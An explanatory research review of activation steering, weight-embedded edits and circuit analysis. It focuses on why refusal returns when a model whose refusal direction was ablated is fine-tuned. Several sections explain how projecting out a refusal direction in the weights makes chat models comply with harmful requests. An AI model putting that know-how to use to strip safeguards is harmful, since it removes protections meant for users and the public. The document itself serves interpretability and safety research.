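# Tracing how a behaviour returns when a steered language model is fine-tuned

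## What steering, fine-tuning and circuits are

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally, without training it on new examples. Researchers look for a direction in the model's internal state that goes with some behaviour, such as answering briefly or refusing a request, and then strengthen or remove it. They can do this each time the model runs, or build the change permanently into its weights, the numbers that training sets. Users of a released model often fine-tune it, training it further on their own data, which may work against the steering. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that the old behaviour can return while the change to the weights stays almost intact. Nobody yet knows how it returns. Finding out requires some background in how steering and fine-tuning act on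 a model, and in how researchers isolate a circuit, the part of a network that produces a behaviour.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. This is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. A stack of layers then updates the vector. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

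Each layer receives the stream at position i as xᵢ. It first computes yᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), then passes yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ) to the next layer. (These formulas omit some normalisation steps.) After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each copying information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Elhage and colleagues divide each head into a QK circuit, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, and an OV circuit, which sets what the head takes from those tokens and what it adds to the current token's stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs both end by multiplying by an output matrix, so a component with inner activations z and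 output matrix W adds the vector Wz to the stream. That vector stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

### Directions and steering

Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. The usual way to estimate one is a difference of means. Take one set of prompts that elicits the behaviour and another that does not, record the activation h at a chosen layer and token for each prompt, average within each set, and subtract:

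v = mean of h over the first set − mean of h over the second set

Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector d. To find a direction for brevity, Glass and colleagues contrasted prompts that asked for a very short summary with prompts that drew long answers, and recorded the activations at the last token of the user's turn. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, but any other systematic difference between the two sets also ends up in d, so the name a researcher gives a direction is always partly a guess.

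With d in hand there are two basic operations. Offset steering adds a fixed amount of the direction, h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength and the sign. Projection removes the direction:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

Here dᵀh is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along d. An offset moves every activation by the same amount, while projection removes exactly the component that each activation has along d.

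### Building the steering into the weights

Projection has a convenient property. Apply it to the vector Wz that a single component adds to the stream:

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The bracket on the right does not depend on z, so one can compute W′ = W − ddᵀW once, store it in place of W, and get the same result with no extra computation when the model runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extend the argument to the whole stream. If every earlier contribution has lost its part along d, the stream that reaches a component has no part along d, and only the new contribution needs editing. The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the stream (token embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs), along with any output biases, because a single unedited matrix could add a part along d again.

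The edit is the difference between the steered and original weights, E = W_steer − W_orig = −ddᵀW. Every column of E is a multiple of d, so the edit to each matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

A factor a between 0 and 1 makes the removal partial: W′ = W − a·ddᵀW. Flipping the sign amplifies the direction instead:

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

By the same algebra, the part of Wz along d grows by a factor of 1 + a, and the part perpendicular to d stays the same. Repeating a projection has no further effect, whereas amplification compounds each time it is applied. The weight edit therefore differs from rescaling the running total after every layer, because it scales each contribution only once, as it enters the stream.

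Offsets do not fit this scheme, because no matrix acting on a varying z can produce a constant. Arditi and colleagues point out that an offset can instead go into the bias of an MLP, a constant vector that some layers add to their output. Glass and colleagues' conclusion that the weights cannot absorb an offset therefore holds only for the matrices.

The algebra is easy to check in two dimensions. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let z = (2, 1).

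- **Original output:** Wz = (5, 5), and its extent along d is 0.6·5 + 0.8·5 = 7.
- **Projection at run time:** (5, 5) − 7·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d.
- **Projection in the weights:** dᵀW = (2, 3), so ddᵀW has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting leaves W′ with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6), and W′z = (0.8, −0.6) again.
- **Amplification with a = 0.5:** W′ has the rows (2.6, 1.9) and (1.8, 4.2), and W′z = (7.1, 7.8). Its extent along d is 10.5, one and a half times 7, and the perpendicular part is still (0.8, −0.6).

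If the input is instead z = (3, −2), the original output is (4, −3), which has no component along d, so the amplified matrix returns it unchanged. An offset of 2d would have moved it to (5.2, −1.4). Amplification can strengthen a feature that is already present, as Glass and colleagues note, but it cannot create one.

### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on prompts paired with reference answers. For each token of a reference answer, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives that token. Even a few refusals among thousands of ordinary answers therefore push the model towards the exact wording of those refusals. The algorithm can update every weight in the model or train only a small low-rank addition to the weights. The second method, called LoRA, is more common and needs fewer computing resources.

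In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Glass and colleagues describe these scores as a much sparser signal than SFT gives. An answer that the language model never produces cannot receive a reward, although the answers it produces instead can score badly.

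### Circuits and how to find them

To find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects a node to a later node that receives its output through the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph that is sufficient to produce the behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters.

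The basic experiment is activation patching, in which researchers replace one internal activation with its value from another run and see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt with the output of one MLP replaced by the saved value, and check how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts share their language and grammar, so the patch picks out components that process the landmark. Setting the activation to zero would be cruder because it destroys everything the activation carried.

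Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Patching uses a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, which does not. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary. They trust the logit difference most as a measure. This is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in it. However, a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

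Patching every edge separately takes too long in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from node u to node v it multiplies the change in u's output between the clean and the corrupted run, zᵤ′ − zᵤ, by the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The estimate fails where the loss happens to be flat at the clean value, since the gradient there is near zero however steeply the loss changes further along. Hanna and colleagues repaired this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique, and the result is EAP-IG:

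score(u→v) = (zᵤ′ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/T) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/T)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, T

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs, and L is the loss. The method averages the gradient over T evenly spaced blends of the two inputs. Hanna and colleagues found that T = 5 was enough. A search procedure then assembles a circuit from the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as good as plain EAP's. It is still an approximation, though, and on one task, naming the recipient of a gift, circuits built from real patching scores quickly recovered more than 80% of the behaviour, while both gradient methods stalled at about 60% when logit difference was the measure.

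### Faithfulness and overlap

The percentages just given are faithfulness scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, define the score for a circuit C in a model M as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure, usually logit difference. For m(M) the whole model runs normally. For m(∅), every component is at its baseline value, for instance its value on the corrupted input. For m(C), the circuit runs normally and everything outside it sits at the baseline. Suppose that m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3.25 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then 4.25/5 = 0.85, the threshold that Hanna and colleagues use and that Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, adopt for steered models. A companion measure, completeness, puts the circuit at baseline and leaves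 the rest running. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, which means that nothing outside it can do the job alone.

These scores depend on seemingly minor choices in the procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tried several reasonable variants and often got significantly different scores. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, rather than only the selected edges, raised apparent circuit accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

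Overlap measures what fraction of their parts two circuits have in common. Hanna and colleagues divide the number of shared edges (or nodes) by the total number found in at least one of the circuits, |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|. Cheng and colleagues divide by the size of the smaller circuit, |C₁ ∩ C₂| / min(|C₁|, |C₂|). The results can differ widely. If a circuit of 100 edges lies wholly inside one of 1,000, the first formula gives 0.1 and the second gives 1.

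Neither formula shows whether two circuits work in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe toy circuits that illustrate this. Nodes A and B both feed node C, which adds its inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. C needs both inputs if the threshold is 1.5 (an AND gate), but either one is enough if it is 0.5 (an OR gate).

| Run | A | B | C as AND | C as OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
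| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two circuits share every node and every edge, so their overlap is 1 by either formula. They also give the same output on the clean and corrupted runs, so their faithfulness measured on those runs is the same. They differ only on the mixed runs, because of a single number inside C. Fine-tuning could easily change such a number without adding or removing an edge.

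Hanna and colleagues found something similar in real models when they compared the circuit for naming the country of a given capital with the circuit for naming the category of a given word (for example, diamonds are gems). The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the categories task, perhaps because it is much smaller. Across all their pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness, but it did not predict faithfulness when the overlap was moderate.

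Circuits that differ in structure can also perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one simple copying task from five small models, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but they worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and those circuits differed in both structure and function. Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning therefore requires running each circuit under the other's conditions, however much they overlap.

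### Refusal as the test behaviour

Much of the later evidence concerns refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request, largely for historical reasons. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each they found one difference-of-means direction, computed from harmful and harmless instructions, that largely controlled refusal. When they projected this direction out, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it, the models began to refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore mediates refusal, meaning that changing the direction changes the behaviour. Scores on most general tests hardly changed, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness with questions on conspiracies and stereotypes.

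Refusal is also easy to measure. One can search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This misjudges a model that apologises and then complies, so Arditi and colleagues added a classifier for harmful content. For quick tests of an intervention, they used the log-odds that the answer's first token is one that typically opens that model's refusals. This gives a continuous measure from a single token, which is the kind patching needs.

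Arditi and colleagues presented their result as an existence proof and did not settle what the direction represents; it might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate the picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 would mean identical) and some pairs close to perpendicular. Steering along any of them has much the same effect on behaviour, but ablation shows that several refusal components remain. A model with one refusal direction removed may still contain others that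 fine-tuning could build on.

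## An experiment in which the behaviour came back and the edit stayed

Glass and colleagues steered two behaviours, one of which was refusal, to test how well a weight edit withstands later training. They edited five chat models, fine-tuned them on ordinary data, and then separately measured how the models behaved and how much of the edit remained. On average, the models refused 90% of harmful requests before the edit and 6% after it. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate to 61% but cancelled less than 1% of the edit in every model.

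Recovery here means the return of the old behaviour by any mechanism, and reversal means the cancellation of the edit in the weights. Full reversal would cause recovery if nothing else in the model changed. In this experiment, recovery occurred with almost no reversal. The models may well have learned to produce the behaviour in a way that bypasses the edit, but the weight measurements alone don't show this.

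### The models and their training

Glass and colleagues used three Llama models, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, which range from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They applied two edits to separate copies of each model. Refusal ablation removed everything the output matrices write along the refusal direction in the Llama models, and a share that varied by layer in Qwen and SOLAR. Brevity amplification strengthened a direction for short answers in all five models, also by varying amounts. They then fine-tuned each edited model separately with SFT and with RLHF, for a total of 20 runs. They let training change every weight because they considered this the worst case for the edit. They expect the edit to survive LoRA as well, but did not test it.

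For SFT they used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of questions with answers written by larger models. They estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals, so each model was trained on about 260 refusals, or roughly one for every four batches of 256 examples.

For RLHF, Glass and colleagues ran about 420 PPO updates on prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. A similar share of that dataset consists of refusals, but PPO does not use them, so the pressure to refuse came only from low scores for complying with harmful requests. The learning rate was a tenth of that in SFT. Because the data and settings differ in so many ways, they warn against attributing a gap between the SFT and RLHF results to the training method.

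They measured refusal on 100 harmful requests, using another language model as the judge. The judge agreed with a simple phrase search on 92.4% of 3,000 answers, and most of the disagreements were over answers that gave a warning and then complied.

To measure brevity, they wrote their own prompts, published as *long elicit prompts*, and set 300 of them aside for testing. Typical ones are "Explain how photosynthesis works" and "Why is the ocean salty?". Every test prompt ended with a request for a very brief summary, so the results measure answer length only when the user has asked for brevity.

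### How much of the steering survived

Glass and colleagues express the result as preservation, P, the share of the steering effect that is left after fine-tuning:

P = (R_base − R_ft) / (R_base − R_steer)

R is the refusal rate of the original model (base), the edited model (steer) and the edited model after fine-tuning (ft). For brevity, mean answer length L takes the place of R. A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that the model is back where it started. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the requests originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after SFT, so

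P = (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

and a little under half of the effect survived. The full results for refusal were:

| Model | Original | Edited | After SFT | P, SFT | After RLHF | P, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 8% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 3% | 1.01 |
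| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 10% | 0.89 |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 0.31 | 7% | 0.98 |

After RLHF, the edited models still rarely refused. After SFT, all five refused far more often than they had right after the edit, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. SOLAR's P is slightly negative because it refused slightly more often than it had before the edit, but the 95% interval (−0.20 to 0.10) includes zero.

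Brevity held up better. The lengths are in tokens:

| Model | Original | Edited | After SFT | P, SFT | After RLHF | P, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
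| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

SFT left the Llama models' answers as short as the edit had made them, or shorter. SOLAR's answers returned to their length before the edit. Qwen has a low P too, but it already gave very short answers on request, so the edit had shortened them by only 14 tokens, and SFT added 10 back. Glass and colleagues came to regard Qwen as a poor test case for brevity.

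Sampling error is too small to explain the refusal results. With 100 requests, the 95% intervals after SFT extend about 10 points either side of the measured rate, and none comes near the edited model's rate before SFT. Random variation between training runs is harder to judge. Glass and colleagues repeated one condition five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%, but that condition was RLHF on Qwen, where refusal hardly changed. SFT runs, in which refusal rises by 40 to 70 points, might vary much more.

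### What the controls can rule out

Glass and colleagues ran the same SFT on the five unedited models to check whether it produces high refusal rates in any model. Mean refusal rose from 90% to 94%, and they conclude that SFT undid the effect of the ablation in the edited models.

The control is weaker than it looks because four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96% of the requests, which left their refusal rates almost no room to rise. Only SOLAR, which started at 60%, could show a clear increase, and it rose to 79%. Perhaps 260 refusals are enough to teach refusal to a model that largely lacks it, and the edited models learned at least some of their refusal from scratch. A pretrained model that had never learned to refuse, fine-tuned on the same data, would have been a more informative control.

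The edited SOLAR still refuses 17 points less often than an unedited SOLAR that went through the same SFT (62% against 79%), so the edit kept some of its effect. SOLAR's P indicates that the whole effect was lost because it compares the edited model with the original one. Across all five models, the mean gap in refusal rate between edited and unedited versions was 84 points before SFT and 33 points after it, so about 39% of the effect remained, somewhat more than the 31% suggested by P.

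For brevity, the correction goes the other way, because some of the apparent preservation came from RLHF itself. RLHF also shortened the unedited models' answers, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. The gap between unedited and edited models shrank from 47 tokens to about 37, even though the mean P of 1.03 looks like perfect preservation. The edit still clearly shortened answers after RLHF. Glass and colleagues report no control for brevity under SFT, so it is unclear whether SFT undid the edit in SOLAR or just made SOLAR wordier in general.

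### What happened to the weights

To see how much of the edit was left, it helps to look at one small part of each output matrix. For a matrix W and a direction d, the product dᵀW is a row of numbers, one for each inner activation that feeds the matrix. It determines how much the component writes along d: for inner activations z, the amount is (dᵀW)z. Full ablation sets this row to zero, and amplification makes it longer. Glass and colleagues' main measure, the vector recovery ratio, compares the lengths of the rows:

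ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖)

A ρ of 0 means the row is as long as the edit left it, and a ρ of 1 means it has regained its original length. Across the 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02.

Length alone does not reveal which way a row points, so they added a second measure. Let U = W_ft − W_steer be everything that fine-tuning changed, and let E be the edit, as before. The reversal fraction is

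rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖E‖² does the same for E with itself. If fine-tuning subtracted exactly half of the edit, rev would be 0.5. If it changed the weights only in ways unrelated to the edit, rev would be 0, however large the changes. The largest value in any run was 0.79%, and the mean was 0.09%.

This is good evidence against reversal, even in a single matrix. A 32-layer Llama model has 64 of the matrices these figures cover. If the edits to them were about equally large, completely undoing one would give a rev of 1.6%, twice the highest value Glass and colleagues found.

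Fine-tuning did, however, change the weights along d. Relative to the original weights, the update along d was on average 2.9 times as large as the update along random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, because training changes an output matrix mainly along directions that matter to later computation, and d is one of those. The same figure for d in the unedited models after SFT would have been a useful comparison, but Glass and colleagues do not report it.

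| Condition | Behaviour lost (1 − P) | ρ | Update along d | Ratio to random directions | rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation, SFT | 0.69 | 0.0102 | 2.13% | 2.52 | 0.268% |
| Brevity, SFT | 0.27 | 0.0004 | 1.35% | 1.65 | 0.043% |
| Refusal ablation, RLHF | 0.02 | 0.0053 | 0.71% | 4.06 | 0.042% |
| Brevity, RLHF | −0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.65% | 3.45 | 0.009% |

Across the 20 runs, Glass and colleagues found no significant correlation between ρ and the loss of the steered behaviour (r = 0.23, p = 0.32), and they conclude that the two are largely independent. Twenty runs are too few to support that conclusion, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.24 to 0.61, which includes a fairly strong link. The condition means in the table also suggest there may be one, since the conditions that lost more of the steered behaviour had larger updates along d and higher values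 of rev. SOLAR after refusal ablation and SFT had both the highest rev and the most complete recovery. SFT also used a higher learning rate and moved the weights further in general, so the pattern may mean little, but it is still a reason not to treat the small changes along d as noise.

In the six runs with full ablation, Glass and colleagues also compared the directions of the new and original rows. The mean cosine was 0.071, so the new rows were almost perpendicular to the old ones. But two random rows of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the new rows pointed very slightly more towards the originals than random rows would.

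This near-perpendicularity, which Glass and colleagues give as the reason for the low ρ, explains it only for the partial edits. If an edit has shortened a row from 1 to 0.5 and fine-tuning adds a piece of length 0.02 at right angles to it, the row's length rises only to 0.5004, and ρ is 0.0008. If the edit had removed the row completely, the same piece would be the whole new row, and ρ would be 0.02 whichever way the piece pointed. So ρ measures everything that fine-tuning wrote back along d in the fully ablated Llama models, but can miss most of it in Qwen and SOLAR.

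### From an intact edit to other pathways

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* concludes that the recovered behaviour must come from other pathways, because the models did not undo the edit. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* (2026), goes further in its abstract and suggests that fine-tuning "develops alternate pathways" that weaken the edit's effect. Written out in full, the argument for refusal runs roughly like this:

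1. The edit suppressed refusal by cutting what the output matrices write along d.
2. After SFT, refusal came back.
3. The rows along d in those matrices hardly moved back towards their original values.
4. So the models still write little along d when they read a harmful request.
5. So refusal now depends on something other than d.

The algebra of the edit and the drop in refusal right after it support the first step. The second and third steps are measurements and look solid apart from the gaps in the controls. Glass and colleagues did not measure the fourth, which concerns activations, while their evidence concerns weights. A component's output depends on both its weights and its inputs, and comparing weights leaves out the inputs.

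The size of a weight can be a poor guide to its effect, even in simple cases. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied individual weights that earlier researchers had found to be critical. When they set these weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a small open model, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was multiplied by more than 3,600. In five other models, they removed weights chosen only because they were large, and this had no measurable effect.

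### How a tiny row could restore the signal

An example with invented numbers shows how the fourth step could fail. Suppose a component has only two inner activations, and its original row along d is (0.02, 0.9998), which has length 1. A harmful request produces the inner activations z = (10, 0), which has length 10. The cosine between the row and z is 0.02, so the component writes 1 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 along d.

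Full ablation replaces the row with (0, 0), so the component writes nothing along d. Fine-tuning then adds the row (0.02, 0). This row is a fiftieth as long as the original, but it points the same way as the input, so the component writes 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. On this request, the direction is as active as before the edit. Yet ρ is 0.02/1, or 2%, and rev is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, so someone who looked only at the weights would report that the edit was intact.

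Whether real models could do this depends on how closely the original rows aligned with the inputs. If the cosine between them was c, the shortest new row that restores the full signal has c times the original length, which gives ρ = c and rev = c². The highest ρ after refusal ablation and SFT was 0.0186. In a fully ablated matrix, that allows complete restoration only if c was below about 0.02, which is no closer an alignment than chance would produce for rows with thousands of entries. A component that responded specifically to harmful requests probably had a higher c. With c = 0.1, a ρ of 0.02 could restore at most a fifth of the signal.

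The measured cosine supports the same conclusion. If the new rows lined up with the inputs, as in the example, the cosine between new and old rows would equal c. Glass and colleagues' average of 0.071 would then put the restored share at about a quarter at most (0.0186/0.071). This estimate is rough because the figures are averages over many matrices and real updates mix many unrelated changes. It also assumes that harmful requests still produce inner activations of the same size after fine-tuning, which nobody has checked. The tiny new rows seem more likely to have restored some of the signal than all of it. That might be enough to explain the result, since refusal itself came back only in part in the Llama models, and a decision to refuse need not vary smoothly with the signal.

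Fine-tuning sometimes produces updates of this kind. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on a single MLP output matrix in Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as consistently choosing the risky option. They then recorded the vector that the adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors lay along the same line, so the adapter had in effect learned to add one direction, whatever the text was about. An update like that along d would only have to line up with something that most inputs have in common, and would not need to rebuild the old row's response to particular inputs.

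A model with the refusal direction always switched on might not refuse everything. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to be added at a fixed position on every prompt, and it made the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present. They traced part of this effect to attention. The vector seems to have changed what the last token attended to, so the answer depended on whether the trigger was in the prompt. A constant push along d might well raise refusal rates on harmless requests after SFT, so those rates would be a useful clue, but Glass and colleagues tested refusal only on harmful requests.

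### When the inputs change instead

The signal along d can also change while the row stays the same. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a version that others had fine-tuned on medical data. They measured how much one layer's output matrices wrote along the refusal direction on 200 harmful prompts. The amount was about a quarter lower in the fine-tuned model, and almost none of the drop came from changes in that layer's own weights, because earlier layers were sending it different inputs.

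Nobody had steered this model beforehand, and its signal fell, whereas the signal in Glass and colleagues' models would have had to rise. But the result shows that weights and activations along a refusal direction can diverge substantially during ordinary fine-tuning.

Changed inputs cannot restore the signal from a fully ablated matrix, because a row of zeros outputs zero for any input. They could restore it in Qwen and SOLAR, where the ablation left part of the signal in place. Those two models also recovered the most refusal, but the brevity results count against the partial edits as the explanation. All five models had brevity edits of varying strength, and again only Qwen and SOLAR lost much of the effect under SFT. Something else about the two models may make their behaviour easier for SFT to change.

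SFT could also restore refusal by changing the parts of the model that read the stream. If it restored only a tenth of the signal along d but made later attention heads or MLPs ten times as sensitive to it, refusal would return in full. The measurements would miss the added sensitivity because they cover only the output matrices of attention layers and MLPs. Glass and colleagues did not measure the query, key and value matrices, with which attention heads read the stream, or the token embeddings, which could also have a component along d.

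### Refusal along another direction

In all of these routes, refusal still depends on d. The fifth step of the argument could still be right, because the ablation may have left other refusal directions in place. One candidate is the direction for refusing harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a mean cosine of only about 0.10 between this direction and the usual refusal direction. SFT could extend this direction to harmful requests.

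Training can also move refusal to new places. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three pretrained models to refuse, with largely the same data. The methods were plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the pretrained model's and from those the other two methods produced. The components that affect refusal changed too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the one with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30 after plain SFT and the MLP in layer 31 after SFT with reasoning. SFT on an edited model might likewise build refusal somewhere new. However, Nguyen and colleagues started with models that had little refusal training, whereas an edited chat model still has most of the components it used for refusal,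 so fine-tuning may be less likely to build new ones.

Glass and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They suggest that d no longer mediates the recovered refusal, in which case steering along d again would not remove it. Developers can produce this state deliberately by training a model while its refusal direction is ablated. If fine-tuning had instead revived the old direction through small new rows, changed inputs or more sensitive readers, a second round of steering should work about as well as the first. Glass and colleagues did not try a second round, and they describe their prediction as a hypothesis. They also did not trace any pathway, so we don't know whether recovery reuses existing circuits or builds new ones. Recording the activations along d during recovered refusals would be a simple first test.

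### How much opposing data it takes

Glass and colleagues attribute the return of refusal to optimisation pressure, meaning that steering fades to the extent that the training data contradict it. OpenOrca contains some refusals, which directly oppose refusal ablation. It has no comparable examples that explicitly encourage long answers, and brevity survived better on average.

But they used only one dataset for each kind of training and never varied the share of examples that opposed the steering, so the link rests on a comparison between two very different behaviours. SOLAR's results don't fit the link well, because the model lost the brevity effect as completely as the refusal ablation, though the data were supposed to oppose only the ablation. Perhaps OpenOrca's ordinary answers also oppose brevity without being labelled that way, since many of them explain their reasoning at length.

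The obvious experiment is to repeat the SFT runs with different numbers of refusals in the data, including none. If the model's refusal rate rose steadily with the number of refusals in the data, that would support Glass and colleagues' account. If the model started refusing again even when the data contained no refusals, the ordinary answers would have to be responsible, and filtering out refusals would not protect the edit.

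## Which parts of a model carry the effect of steering

If fine-tuning had revived the old refusal direction in Glass and colleagues' models, the signal would probably reach the output by the same route as before. Recognising that route requires knowing which connections it uses. Cheng and colleagues traced how steering takes effect in three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B), which they steered but did not fine-tune. About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer carried most of the effect, mainly through the MLPs and the content that attention heads copy between tokens. It hardly mattered which tokens the heads copied from.

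### Patching a steered run against an unsteered one

A circuit search normally compares two prompts, such as one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre. Steering doesn't change the prompt, so Cheng and colleagues instead compare two runs on the same text. In one run, they add a steering vector s to the residual stream at a single layer, at every token. They treat this run as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted. The two runs are identical up to the steering layer, so only later edges can carry the effect.

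They score those edges with an adapted form of EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier:

score(u→v) = (u_steer − u_base)ᵀ · (1/T) Σₖ ∇ᵥm(H + ((k − ½)/T)·αS), for k = 1, …, T

Here H contains the unsteered states at the steering layer, S repeats s for every token, α sets the strength and sign of the steering, and m is the logit difference. A blend of steered and unsteered states is equivalent to weaker steering, so with T = 10 the formula averages gradients over strengths from 5% to 95% of full strength.

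The other difficulty is that a refusal runs over many tokens, whereas most circuit tasks end after one. Cheng and colleagues treat each token of the response as a separate sample. Suppose steering makes a model refuse to explain the tides. The steered answer begins "I cannot" and the unsteered one "Tides are", so at the first position m is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Tides". Both runs are then given "I" and compared at the next token. Cheng and colleagues drop positions where both runs predict the same token, because m is zero there. For example, both may well predict "that" after "I cannot help with". In Gemma this left about 40,000 of 154,000 positions, and an edge's final score is its average over them.

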